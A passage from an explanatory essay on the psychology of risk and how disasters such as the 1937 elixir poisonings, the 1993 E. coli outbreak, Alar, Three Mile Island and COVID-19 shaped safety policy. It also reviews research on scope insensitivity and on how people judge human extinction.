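Online participants also seem attentive enough to respond to a victim's identity. In Majumder and colleagues' experiment, people offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less when the children had Russian names and nationality than when they were American. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025) used the same online platform and found a preference of about half a standard deviation for helping one's own group. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and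 stories of a child strengthened people's feelings but did not make them willing to give more. In one experiment, a personal letter from a dead child's parents even lowered the amount people were willing to give.

So imaginary money probably explains at most part of the gap between the early and later results. Repeating the Rokia experiment with cash and enough people would test this directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-cent difference, the experiment would need about 3,100 people with $5 each to spend, or around $16,000 in cash.

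### What happens as the number of victims grows

Majumder and colleagues point out that their result is still strange. If saving one child is worth $3, saving eight should be worth more. A single victim may have no special appeal, but the number of victims did not seem to matter either. This is scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a remedy almost the same whether it helps few people or many. Compassion fade is the stronger claim that people help *less* as the number in need grows.

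The classic demonstration of scope insensitivity used contingent valuation, in which people say what they would pay for something that has no market price. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes the method as a way to estimate the value people place on things simply because they exist. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers how much they would pay to prevent migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. They varied the number of birds between versions of the questionnaire.

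| Birds saved each year | Average amount offered |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

A hundred times as many birds raised the offer by 10%.

The result had legal and financial consequences because governments wanted to use such surveys to set the damages polluters pay. Carson notes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that Desvousges and several other critics of the method testified for oil and chemical companies before a federal panel on its reliability. These ties are a reason to examine the study closely, but they do not make it wrong.

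The objections to its design are stronger. The questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the whole population. Someone who paid attention to these shares, as people did in Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments, would have seen three very small numbers. Economic theory also predicts only that people will pay more for more of something they still want, not that they will pay in proportion to the amount. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't usually pay $8,000 to save 200,000, and the first birds saved may matter more to it than later ones.

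Carson reviewed formal tests of this prediction and disputed the claim that surveys generally fail them. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson, Flores and Meade (2001) argue that careful design can solve many of the method's alleged problems. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) answered Desvousges in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, part of a continuing dispute over how large a response should count as adequate. The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests, because a survey can pass a statistical test when people pay a little more for a much larger benefit, even if the increase is far less than proportional.

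The main evidence for compassion fade is a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues (2019), *Helping one or helping many?*, which combined 95 samples from 41 studies with 13,259 people in total. As the group of victims grew, people said they would help less and actually helped less. They also expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would have less impact. But group size had no significant effect on empathetic concern for the victims, which is surprising if people help less because they feel less.

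People can sensibly decide not to give when they think their donation would have little effect. Five dollars could feed one child for a while but would make no noticeable difference to a famine affecting three million people. A donor who gives to the child and not to the famine appeal may care about everyone equally and want to see a result. Small and colleagues considered this "drop in the bucket" explanation for their findings and tried to rule it out with the experiment on arithmetic and feelings, since doing sums should not change how much a donation achieves.

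The size of compassion fade is uncertain, partly because the evidence for it comes from the same kind of research as the identifiable victim effect, which almost disappeared after correction for publication bias. Hart and colleagues found no decline in giving as the number of victims rose from one to millions, and Majumder and colleagues found none from one to eight. But *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found compassion fade even though its pictures of single children did not increase giving. The two effects are separate, so compassion fade could be real even if the identifiable victim effect is not.

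### How bad people think human extinction would be

The studies of donations to children and birds involve at most millions of victims. Unlike smaller disasters, extinction also raises the question of how much the loss of all future people matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the total war ends humanity's future.

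Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with catastrophes that kill 80% and 100% of people. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion people and the larger one another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only these deaths will judge the step from no catastrophe to 80% four times as bad as the step from 80% to extinction. Someone who gives equal weight to future people will judge the second step worse if they think extinction would prevent more than 4.8 billion lives that the smaller catastrophe would not. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 4.8 billion people are born in less than 40 years.

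Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to the middle outcome or the one from the middle outcome to extinction. The table shows the percentage who chose the step to extinction, and so judged extinction "uniquely bad".

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
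|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on those who would die immediately. When the victims were zebras, or when people were made sterile instead of killed, the immediate harm was less gripping and more people noticed what made the last 20% different. The American result for sterility, however, fell just short of statistical significance. Reminding people about the future worked at least as well as either change, which suggests that many had not thought about it until reminded. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

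The version with a happy future had the largest effect, but it changed the future participants were judging as well as what they noticed. Participants read that war, crime and depression would disappear, whereas people in a separate sample expected the future to be only about as good as the present. A person can also reject Parfit's view after careful thought. Under some ethical theories, failing to bring a happy person into existence harms nobody, and people in the separate sample were nearly neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better.

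People can judge extinction "not uniquely bad" and still care about preventing it. In the same sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they rated the need to prevent it 6.0 out of 7. The researchers also surveyed people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Only 31 of them answered the version without any prompting, and 86% of those who gave the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad. This judgment may motivate people to work on the problem, but these respondents also had more reason to read the philosophical arguments for it.

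In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) looked at what people would give up to prevent extinction. In a 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another group ranked eight issues in March 2024, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. As with polls on the country's top problem, support was much weaker when people had to weigh the issue against others.

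Only transportation and car crashes ranked below extinction. Car crashes came last, even though they kill particular people every day and their causes are usually known. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reliably prioritize concrete harms over catastrophes, but the survey named no individual victims.

Extinction ranked modestly even though most participants thought it possible. The median American put its chance within a hundred years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15% this century. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%. For a population of 8 billion, a 30% chance amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths.

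Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to make preventing it the top priority. This helped them see how much larger extinction is, and the median chance of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But their answers hardly changed when they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. The training did not change their priorities either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

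People's priorities do not seem to follow from the probabilities they state. They may care more about people who are suffering now, or they may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk of extinction. On average, participants rated how much governments could do about extinction at 5.8 out of 7, and how much ordinary citizens could do at 3.0. Someone who believes this has a reason to favor government action but little reason to go to a protest, much as a small donor has little reason to expect to affect a famine. The surveys took place between July 2022 and March 2024, so opinions about how likely or urgent extinction is may have changed since. The experiments asked about extinction in general, and Coleman and colleagues suggest comparing this with descriptions of a single, concrete cause.

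### Which effects survive, and how large they are

The table sets the early findings beside the later evidence.

| Claim | Early evidence | Later or stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People give more to a named, pictured victim than to statistical ones | $1.66 more out of $5 | About 20 cents before correction for publication bias, under 1 cent after it |
| Identification helps a single victim but not a group | 6% of the variation in offers | 0% in a much larger sample |
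| People give more when someone has already picked the victim | $1.30 more out of $10, and 60 cents more out of $5 | No comparable large test among these studies |
| People help less as the number of victims grows | A decline from one child to two | A decline in the pooled studies, none in several large experiments |
| People respond to numbers far less than in proportion | 10% more money for 100 times as many birds | About $3 for one child or for eight |
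| Without prompting, most people do not judge extinction uniquely bad | 77% of the British public | 81% of the American public and 63% of Oxford students |

The best-supported claim about numbers is the weak form of scope insensitivity. It can explain why a catastrophe gets much less attention than its size would justify, but it does not predict that a small harm will get more attention than a catastrophe. If people respond about equally to one victim and to a million, something other than the number has to explain why a murdered child leads to a law and a warning does not. A name and a photograph probably don't explain this on their own, which matters for campaigns that present AI's dangers through named victims. Cases like Megan Kanka's also had a culprit, heavy news coverage and a remedy that legislators could vote on, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

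## How food poisonings, drug disasters, reactor accidents and pandemics changed law

The combination of victim, culprit, publicity and remedy appears often in the history of safety law. Political scientists study such cases as focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and visible and put a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 to help explain why Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. In his account, problems, proposed policies and politics develop largely separately. A law becomes likely when somebody connects the three, and a disaster can open a brief "window" for doing so.

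### Birkland's theory of focusing events

Kingdon's term "focusing event" was loose enough to include symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it to something he could measure and compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition. An event qualifies if it is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a definable place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will get attention.

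A focusing event needs no human victims under this definition. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and pictures of oil-covered wildlife filled the news. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for 14 years, and public outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock, according to Birkland. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

That case had three features that recur in the successful ones: the harm was visible, organized advocates were ready to explain what it meant, and a remedy already existed in draft. The draft matters because the chance to pass a law is short. The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would require, and then loses interest. Advocates who start writing a bill after the disaster may not finish before that happens.

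Public attention alone can fail to change the law. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which dominate the news but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland has become more cautious about his earlier theory, calling it "at best incomplete" in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he describes as a work in progress. He argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but don't create new policies by themselves.

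### The 1937 drug poisonings

In the 1930s, American law did not require a company to test a drug for safety before selling it. According to FDA's *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration, a bill to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was stuck in Congress for five years before it passed. During that time, the agency put together an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included an eyelash dye that blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, but the exhibition was not enough to get the bill passed.

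Doctors had been safely treating streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and began shipping it in early September as Elixir Sulfanilamide (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

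On October 11, 1937, the American Medical Association received reports of deaths in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the FDA sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles of the elixir. By then the elixir had killed or fatally poisoned people in 15 states. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

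The recall recovered all but 47 of the 1,920 pints the company had distributed. If the recovered pints had killed at the same rate, the death toll would have been about 4,300. The FDA could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. Ballentine notes that the sale would have been legal if the drug had been labeled a "solution".

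The deaths led to a law partly because a dead child's mother wrote to President Roosevelt and asked him to "take steps to prevent such sales of drugs that will take little lives". ACSH, an advocacy group, describes more such letters and a campaign by women's organizations for the strongest possible bill. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa.

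These deaths changed the law, though earlier ones had not. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already caused many deaths and cases of blindness and was still causing them. Those harms also had an identifiable cause, but the elixir killed more than a hundred people within about two months, many of them children with sore throats, and all the bottles came from one company. That difference fits Birkland's emphasis on sudden, concentrated harm.

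The timing also helped. Ballentine writes that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, so the bill might have passed later without the poisonings. The poisonings had a clearer effect on the bill's content. The new law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, which would have stopped the elixir. The deaths also helped pass unrelated provisions on cosmetics, medical devices and factory inspections.

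The 1938 law later helped protect Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. The FDA had not approved it for sale, so the United States narrowly avoided a disaster on that scale. In 1962, after seeing the harm abroad, Congress passed a pending bill to strengthen drug regulation.

### The 1993 hamburger outbreak

The next case began with *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that most laboratories were not looking for. It lives in healthy cattle and can destroy a child's kidneys. *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, describes how investigators traced the outbreak.

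- **December 1992:** San Diego health officials learned of an infected child, who later died. They did not yet know that the case belonged to an outbreak.
- **January 13, 1993:** A physician in Washington State reported a cluster of children with kidney failure.
- **January 16–17:** Investigators compared 16 patients with healthy people of similar age from the same neighborhoods and linked the illness to one restaurant chain, Jack in the Box.
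- **January 18:** A recall of its hamburger patties began. It recovered about 20% of the contaminated ones.

By the end of February the outbreak had caused more than 500 confirmed infections and four deaths in four states. According to CDC, the other three states might never have recognized it without the discovery in Washington. In the Las Vegas area, local laboratories weren't using the test that detects the bacterium. Even a harm to particular people can therefore fail to become a political issue if nobody has identified its cause.

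Federal meat inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which could reveal diseased animals but not bacteria. The National Academy of Sciences had recommended a remedy in 1985, before the outbreak. Every plant would find the points where contamination could enter and monitor them, a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Two more of the academy's reports, in 1987 and 1990, urged inspectors to focus on bacteria and other serious health risks. Consumer groups and inspectors, who suspected deregulation, had resisted earlier attempts to modernize inspection, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's 1995 proposed rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*.

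After the outbreak, victims' parents founded Safe Tables Our Priority and campaigned for regulation, the inspection service's former director of microbiology recalls in a column for the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT, 2023). The service declared the bacterium an illegal contaminant in raw ground beef, the first time it had done so for a disease-causing microbe in raw meat. It proposed its broader rule in February 1995 and published the final version on July 25, 1996, three and a half years after the outbreak. FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required large plants to comply with the HACCP provisions by January 1998 and very small ones by January 2000.

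The table compares the outbreak with the routine toll that FSIS estimated in its 1995 proposal.

| Cause of death in the United States | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The Jack in the Box outbreak | 4 |
| The same bacterium, each year | 200–500 |
| Meat and poultry contaminated with pathogens, each year | More than 4,000, on a high estimate |
| All foodborne pathogens, each year | Up to 7,000 |

Foodborne illness killed 7,000 people a year, as many every five hours as the outbreak killed in total. Most of the victims died one at a time, and few families could have identified the meal responsible. Even outbreaks with a known cause had brought little change. According to an encyclopedia entry at doc.surf, 22 earlier American outbreaks of this bacterium had caused 35 deaths.

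But the response was more proportionate than the first row suggests. FSIS applied the 1996 rule to meat and poultry plants in general and set limits for *Salmonella*, which killed more people than O157:H7. It used an outbreak with four deaths to address a problem it believed was killing thousands. This worked because the same remedy suited both. A rule about how long restaurants must cook hamburgers would have addressed the outbreak but not most of the deaths.

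Routine food poisoning still kills many people. CDC's *Estimates* attributes 931 American deaths in 2019 to seven major pathogens, while an earlier estimate, cited in GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), was over 3,000 a year for a broader range. Because the methods differ, these figures can't be read as a steady decline from 7,000. Worldwide, the World Health Organization (WHO) attributes 1.5 million deaths a year to unsafe food, as reported in CIDRAP's *WHO attributes 866 million yearly illnesses, 1.5 million deaths around the world*, and no single event accounts for that total.

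### Alar and Three Mile Island

The public can also react strongly to the wrong danger. The former microbiology director writes in the IFT column that consumer advocates and the inspection service concentrated on chemical pesticides in the 1980s, when bacteria in food were already killing thousands of people. The most famous pesticide scare of that decade involved Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer.

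In February 1989 the CBS program *60 Minutes* broadcast the findings of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, on Alar, a chemical used on apples. The group estimated that a breakdown product of Alar could cause cancer in one of every 4,200 preschool children from what they ate in their first six years. Schools removed apples from their cafeterias, sales collapsed, and growers in Washington State later put their losses at more than $100 million. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food crops that June.

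Critics treat the episode as a standard example of panic over a trivial risk. Defenders reply that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already decided to move against Alar before the broadcast. The agency estimated a lifetime cancer risk of about 45 in a million, while the group estimated 240 in a million from exposure in early childhood alone. Both figures were cautious upper estimates based on animal experiments, and both exceeded the agency's usual benchmark of one in a million. The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the risk was. The chemical may have deserved a ban, but parents who stopped buying apples gained very little safety. Growers sued CBS for disparaging their product and lost because they could not prove the broadcast false.

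The Alar scare also fits poorly with the idea that people respond only to concrete harm. Nobody could identify a child the chemical had made sick. The threat was a statistical estimate of cancers decades away, but it concerned children, and a worried parent could act on it immediately and easily.

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also caused no identifiable deaths. On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown. The government estimated that people nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray. Epidemiologists disagreed in the 1990s over whether cancer rates had risen downwind, and most found no convincing effect of radiation.

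Whether the response to Three Mile Island was misdirected depends on what the accident caused. The nuclear industry was already in trouble before 1979 because construction costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident, and regulators did not approve the construction of another new reactor until 2012. Some argue that the accident turned the country away from nuclear power and toward coal, whose smoke kills far more people than American reactors ever have. But blaming the accident for all the later deaths from coal would require showing that utilities would otherwise have built the reactors they canceled.

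Some of the response directly addressed the accident's causes. Regulators changed the rules for training operators, designing control rooms and planning evacuations, and the industry founded its own inspection body. In Birkland's comparison, the accident produced fewer concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill. Its effects were harder to see, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already taken their positions. This fits Slovic and colleagues' observation that people drew opposite lessons from the same accident.

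### Pandemics and the cycle of panic and neglect

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 met only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it spread over weeks and affected the whole world, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. It still dominated the political agenda, and the first American law on the virus was signed in March 2020, two days after it was introduced.

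By the third quarter of 2020, Congress had passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19. The largest authorized about $2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care but did not try to prevent a similar crisis. They were writing while the pandemic was still killing people and relief was an obvious priority, so what governments did afterwards is a better test of whether it led them to work on prevention.

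Public health officials describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money arrives during an outbreak and disappears when it ends. Federal grants to prepare American hospitals for emergencies fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion, about 3% of the cost of the 2020 relief law, over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defenses against future pandemics. Congress did not fund the plan, but in December 2022 it passed a smaller reform that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

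International funding followed a similar course. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that preparedness in poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international money. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, began with about $2 billion in total.

The most ambitious response was a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Governments agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO and had withdrawn from the talks. The Assembly left the hardest question, how countries should share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, to a separate annex, which countries were still negotiating in early 2026. The agreement did not yet bind any government, because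 countries could not sign it until the Assembly adopted the annex, and 60 of them would then have to ratify it before it took effect.

The US government prepared for H5N1 bird flu because of what the virus might become. The outbreak that began in 2003 infected no more than 120 people a year. DeLeo and colleagues found that an increase of about eight cases worldwide was associated with roughly a third more mentions of emerging diseases in the record of Congress. For SARS, an increase of 685 cases was associated with about a sixth more mentions. In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion for pandemic preparations, and Congress provided most of it within a year, before any American had caught H5N1. Bush had also been reading a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how poor preparation could hurt him politically.

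### Voters, relief and preparedness

Politicians may neglect prevention because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in all 3,141 American counties. They compared the vote share of the president's party in each county with federal spending there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes from one election to the next.

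Doubling disaster relief before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point. On average, voters did not respond to preparedness spending, though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

They offer several possible reasons. Relief usually goes to individuals, while a levee protects everyone behind it. Journalists film rescues and ignore drainage works. The benefit may arrive under a different president, and nobody can see the flood damage a levee prevented. Simple impatience explains less than one might expect. More than $7 of the $15 came within a single election cycle, so even a voter who cared only about the next four years had good reason to prefer preparedness.

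In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that the public does want prevention. Voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of, so election returns can understate their support for it. In national surveys, large majorities favored spending more on prevention, even when this meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents preferred candidates who invested in it. Many mentioned prevention in their own words before the researchers raised it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures, which suggests that voters act on this support.

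Gilens and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier survey in which Americans divided $100 million between the two purposes. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, far above its share of actual federal spending. Respondents who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness.

The two studies are compatible if people want prevention but do not notice when a politician provides it. A survey describes a hypothetical candidate's spending to respondents, whereas a real president's flood wall competes for attention with everything else in the news. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators also underestimate how much their constituents care about prevention. Disasters could then matter more because they show politicians what people want than because they change what people want.

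### Nuclear war and the ozone layer

People have sometimes mobilized against catastrophes that had not happened. In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, partly in support of this "freeze". Voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it that year approved it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and President Reagan easily won reelection in 1984 against an opponent who favored a freeze. The freeze never became policy, and historians still disagree about how far the movement pushed Reagan toward the arms-control treaty he signed in 1987.

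*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached about 100 million Americans in November 1983. Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Its effect on everyone else is less certain, since surveys from just before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions on defense policy. The antinuclear movement's largest demonstration had taken place more than a year earlier, so the film can't explain the movement's rise.

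*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises AI campaigners to emphasize everyday harms. It responds to this case by arguing that nuclear war was already concrete. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

In the 1950s, scientists found radioactive strontium from nuclear bomb tests in milk and in children's teeth, and opponents of testing built campaigns around it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Tests moved underground and the fallout declined, but the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled over the next quarter century. People had mobilized against the smaller harm that was reaching their children, and they largely stopped protesting once it declined, although the catastrophic risk remained.

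Wartime memory explains the revival of the 1980s less well. Hiroshima may have been necessary for the movement, but it doesn't explain the timing, since memories of it were fresher in 1975, when few people marched. By 1982, arms talks had stalled, new missiles were going to Europe, and American officials were discussing how to fight a nuclear war. Campaigners also had a remedy simple enough to put on a ballot.

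Action to protect the ozone layer is harder to explain as a response to concrete harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Americans began buying fewer aerosol sprays, and the government banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. British scientists reported the "hole" over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century.

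Skin cancer made the future harm from chlorofluorocarbons easy to imagine. It was a familiar disease, and doctors had treated Reagan for it in 1985 and 1987. But it was not a concrete harm by the definition used here, because no doctor could attribute any patient's cancer to chlorofluorocarbons. If any familiar element were enough, the claim that skin cancer made the danger concrete would also be impossible to refute, because nearly every catastrophe resembles something people already know.

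Cost may have mattered as much as imagination. A few companies made most of the gases, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. Consumers could switch to a pump spray without giving up much. Governments that tried to limit climate change soon afterwards had no comparably cheap replacement for coal and oil.

### Disasters that changed nothing

Almost all of these cases are famous because of what they led to. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, says scholars commonly hold that new regulation follows a crisis or scandal. Even if every safety law had followed a disaster, that would show little about the effect of disasters unless we also knew how many were not followed by a law.

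Suppose that five of 100 disasters lead to new laws, and a historian finds that somebody had already drafted a remedy in four of those five. To tell whether the drafts mattered, the historian also has to check the other 95 disasters. If a draft existed in 76 of them, the proportion is 80% in both groups, and having a draft made no difference. Drafts are common, since some expert or advocate has usually proposed something, and historians have more reason to look for one when a law has passed.

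Birkland acknowledges that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", because researchers learn how much attention an event attracts only by watching what happens after it. A disaster is then called a powerful focusing event because the law changed, and its power seems to explain the change. Comparing events of the same kind, as he did with oil spills and earthquakes, reduces this circularity because researchers can choose the events before looking at their results.

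The earlier *E. coli* outbreaks show how hard it is to count the disasters that failed to change the law. Taken separately, 22 of the first 23 outbreaks did not transform meat inspection. But after two small outbreaks in 1982, government microbiologists developed methods to detect the bacterium, and without such tests investigators could not have identified it in 1993. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to come after repeated experience with a problem and seldom after a single event. Some disasters that seem to have changed nothing may have produced the knowledge or the draft rule needed for reform after a later one.

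## What research on climate change shows about distance, experience and fear

Climate change offers a test of whether repeated harm teaches people to act. Campaigners have tried for decades to mobilize the public against a threat that builds slowly, affects the whole world and has no single culprit. In the 2000s, many psychologists argued that the response was weak because the danger seemed far away and most people had only read about it. Both explanations imply that people would do more if the threat felt closer. Researchers have since tested this in dozens of countries, and the evidence for an effect on beliefs is much stronger than the evidence for an effect on behavior.

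### Learning about rare dangers from experience

People can learn about a risk by living with it or by reading a description of it. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber argued that experience worries people more than description does, but misleads them about rare events.

Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding a town disastrously in any year. The chance that a resident sees no such flood in 30 years is

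*0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%*

So about three in four people who live beside such rivers for 30 years will have seen nothing to worry about. They can reason sensibly from that experience and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The other part of Weber's argument is that recent events influence people more than old ones. In a simple model of this kind of learning, people adjust their estimate of the risk a little every year:

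*new estimate = old estimate + w × (this year's outcome − old estimate)*

The outcome is 1 in a year with a flood and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight people give to the latest year. If *w* is 0.2 and a flood hits a town where nobody expected one, a resident's estimate changes as follows.

| Quiet years since the flood | Resident's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
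| 10 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 0.02% |

The true risk is 1% throughout. The resident overestimates it for 13 years after the flood, then underestimates it until the next one. Since such floods come about once a century, the estimate is too low roughly 87% of the time. The same way of learning produces both the brief overreaction and the long neglect, much like the rise and fall in earthquake insurance after a quake.

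People can partly correct for this by watching other towns. If a thousand towns face the same risk independently, about ten flood every year, and the news will report those floods. Nobody can learn about human extinction this way, because everyone alive to judge the risk has only seen years in which it did not happen.

Weber and two colleagues used decks of cards to show the difference between experience and description. One group drew as many sample cards as they liked before choosing a deck to play for real money. Another group saw pie charts of the odds. In each row of the table, the two options are worth the same on average.

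| Choice | Took the certain amount after sampling cards | Took the certain amount after seeing the odds |
|---|---|---|
| $9 for certain, or a 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 for certain, or a 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |

People who sampled cards acted as if the rare outcome hardly mattered, whether it was winning nothing or winning $10. One reason is that some may never have seen it. Someone who draws ten cards has a 35% chance of missing an outcome that appears on one card in ten. People who saw the odds gave the rare outcome much more weight.

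Statistics about a rare harm can influence people more than experience does. Weber gives the example of parents who decide against a childhood vaccine after reading that it causes a seizure in about one child in 14,000, while doctors who have vaccinated thousands of children without trouble recommend it. But people also ignore small probabilities altogether, as when residents of flood plains turn down subsidized insurance. Weber suggests that dread may determine which response people have, but treats this as a hypothesis to test. A warning about an unlikely catastrophe could therefore get too much weight or none.

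Weber also doubted that gradual warming would cause much dread. People know what hot weather is like, and they may feel they have some control, since someone in Miami can imagine moving to Vancouver. A sudden global catastrophe, like the one in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, seemed more likely to frighten them. If so, campaigners who talk only about familiar, local effects could be leaving out what people find most alarming about climate change.

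### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or the kind of people affected. Weber drew on construal level theory, the idea that people think more abstractly about distant things than near ones. A year before a friend's wedding, for example, a guest may think about love and celebration, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there. Applied to climate change, the theory suggests that coastal flooding in 50 years is too abstract to cause worry, while the cost of preventing it is immediate and easy to picture.

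The theory's central claim did badly in a large test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 78 laboratories and 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of an everyday action, one about its purpose and one about how to do it. Locking a door, for example, could be described as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". The theory predicts that people who imagine the action as distant will choose the purpose more often.

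The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers support the theory.

| Kind of distance | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
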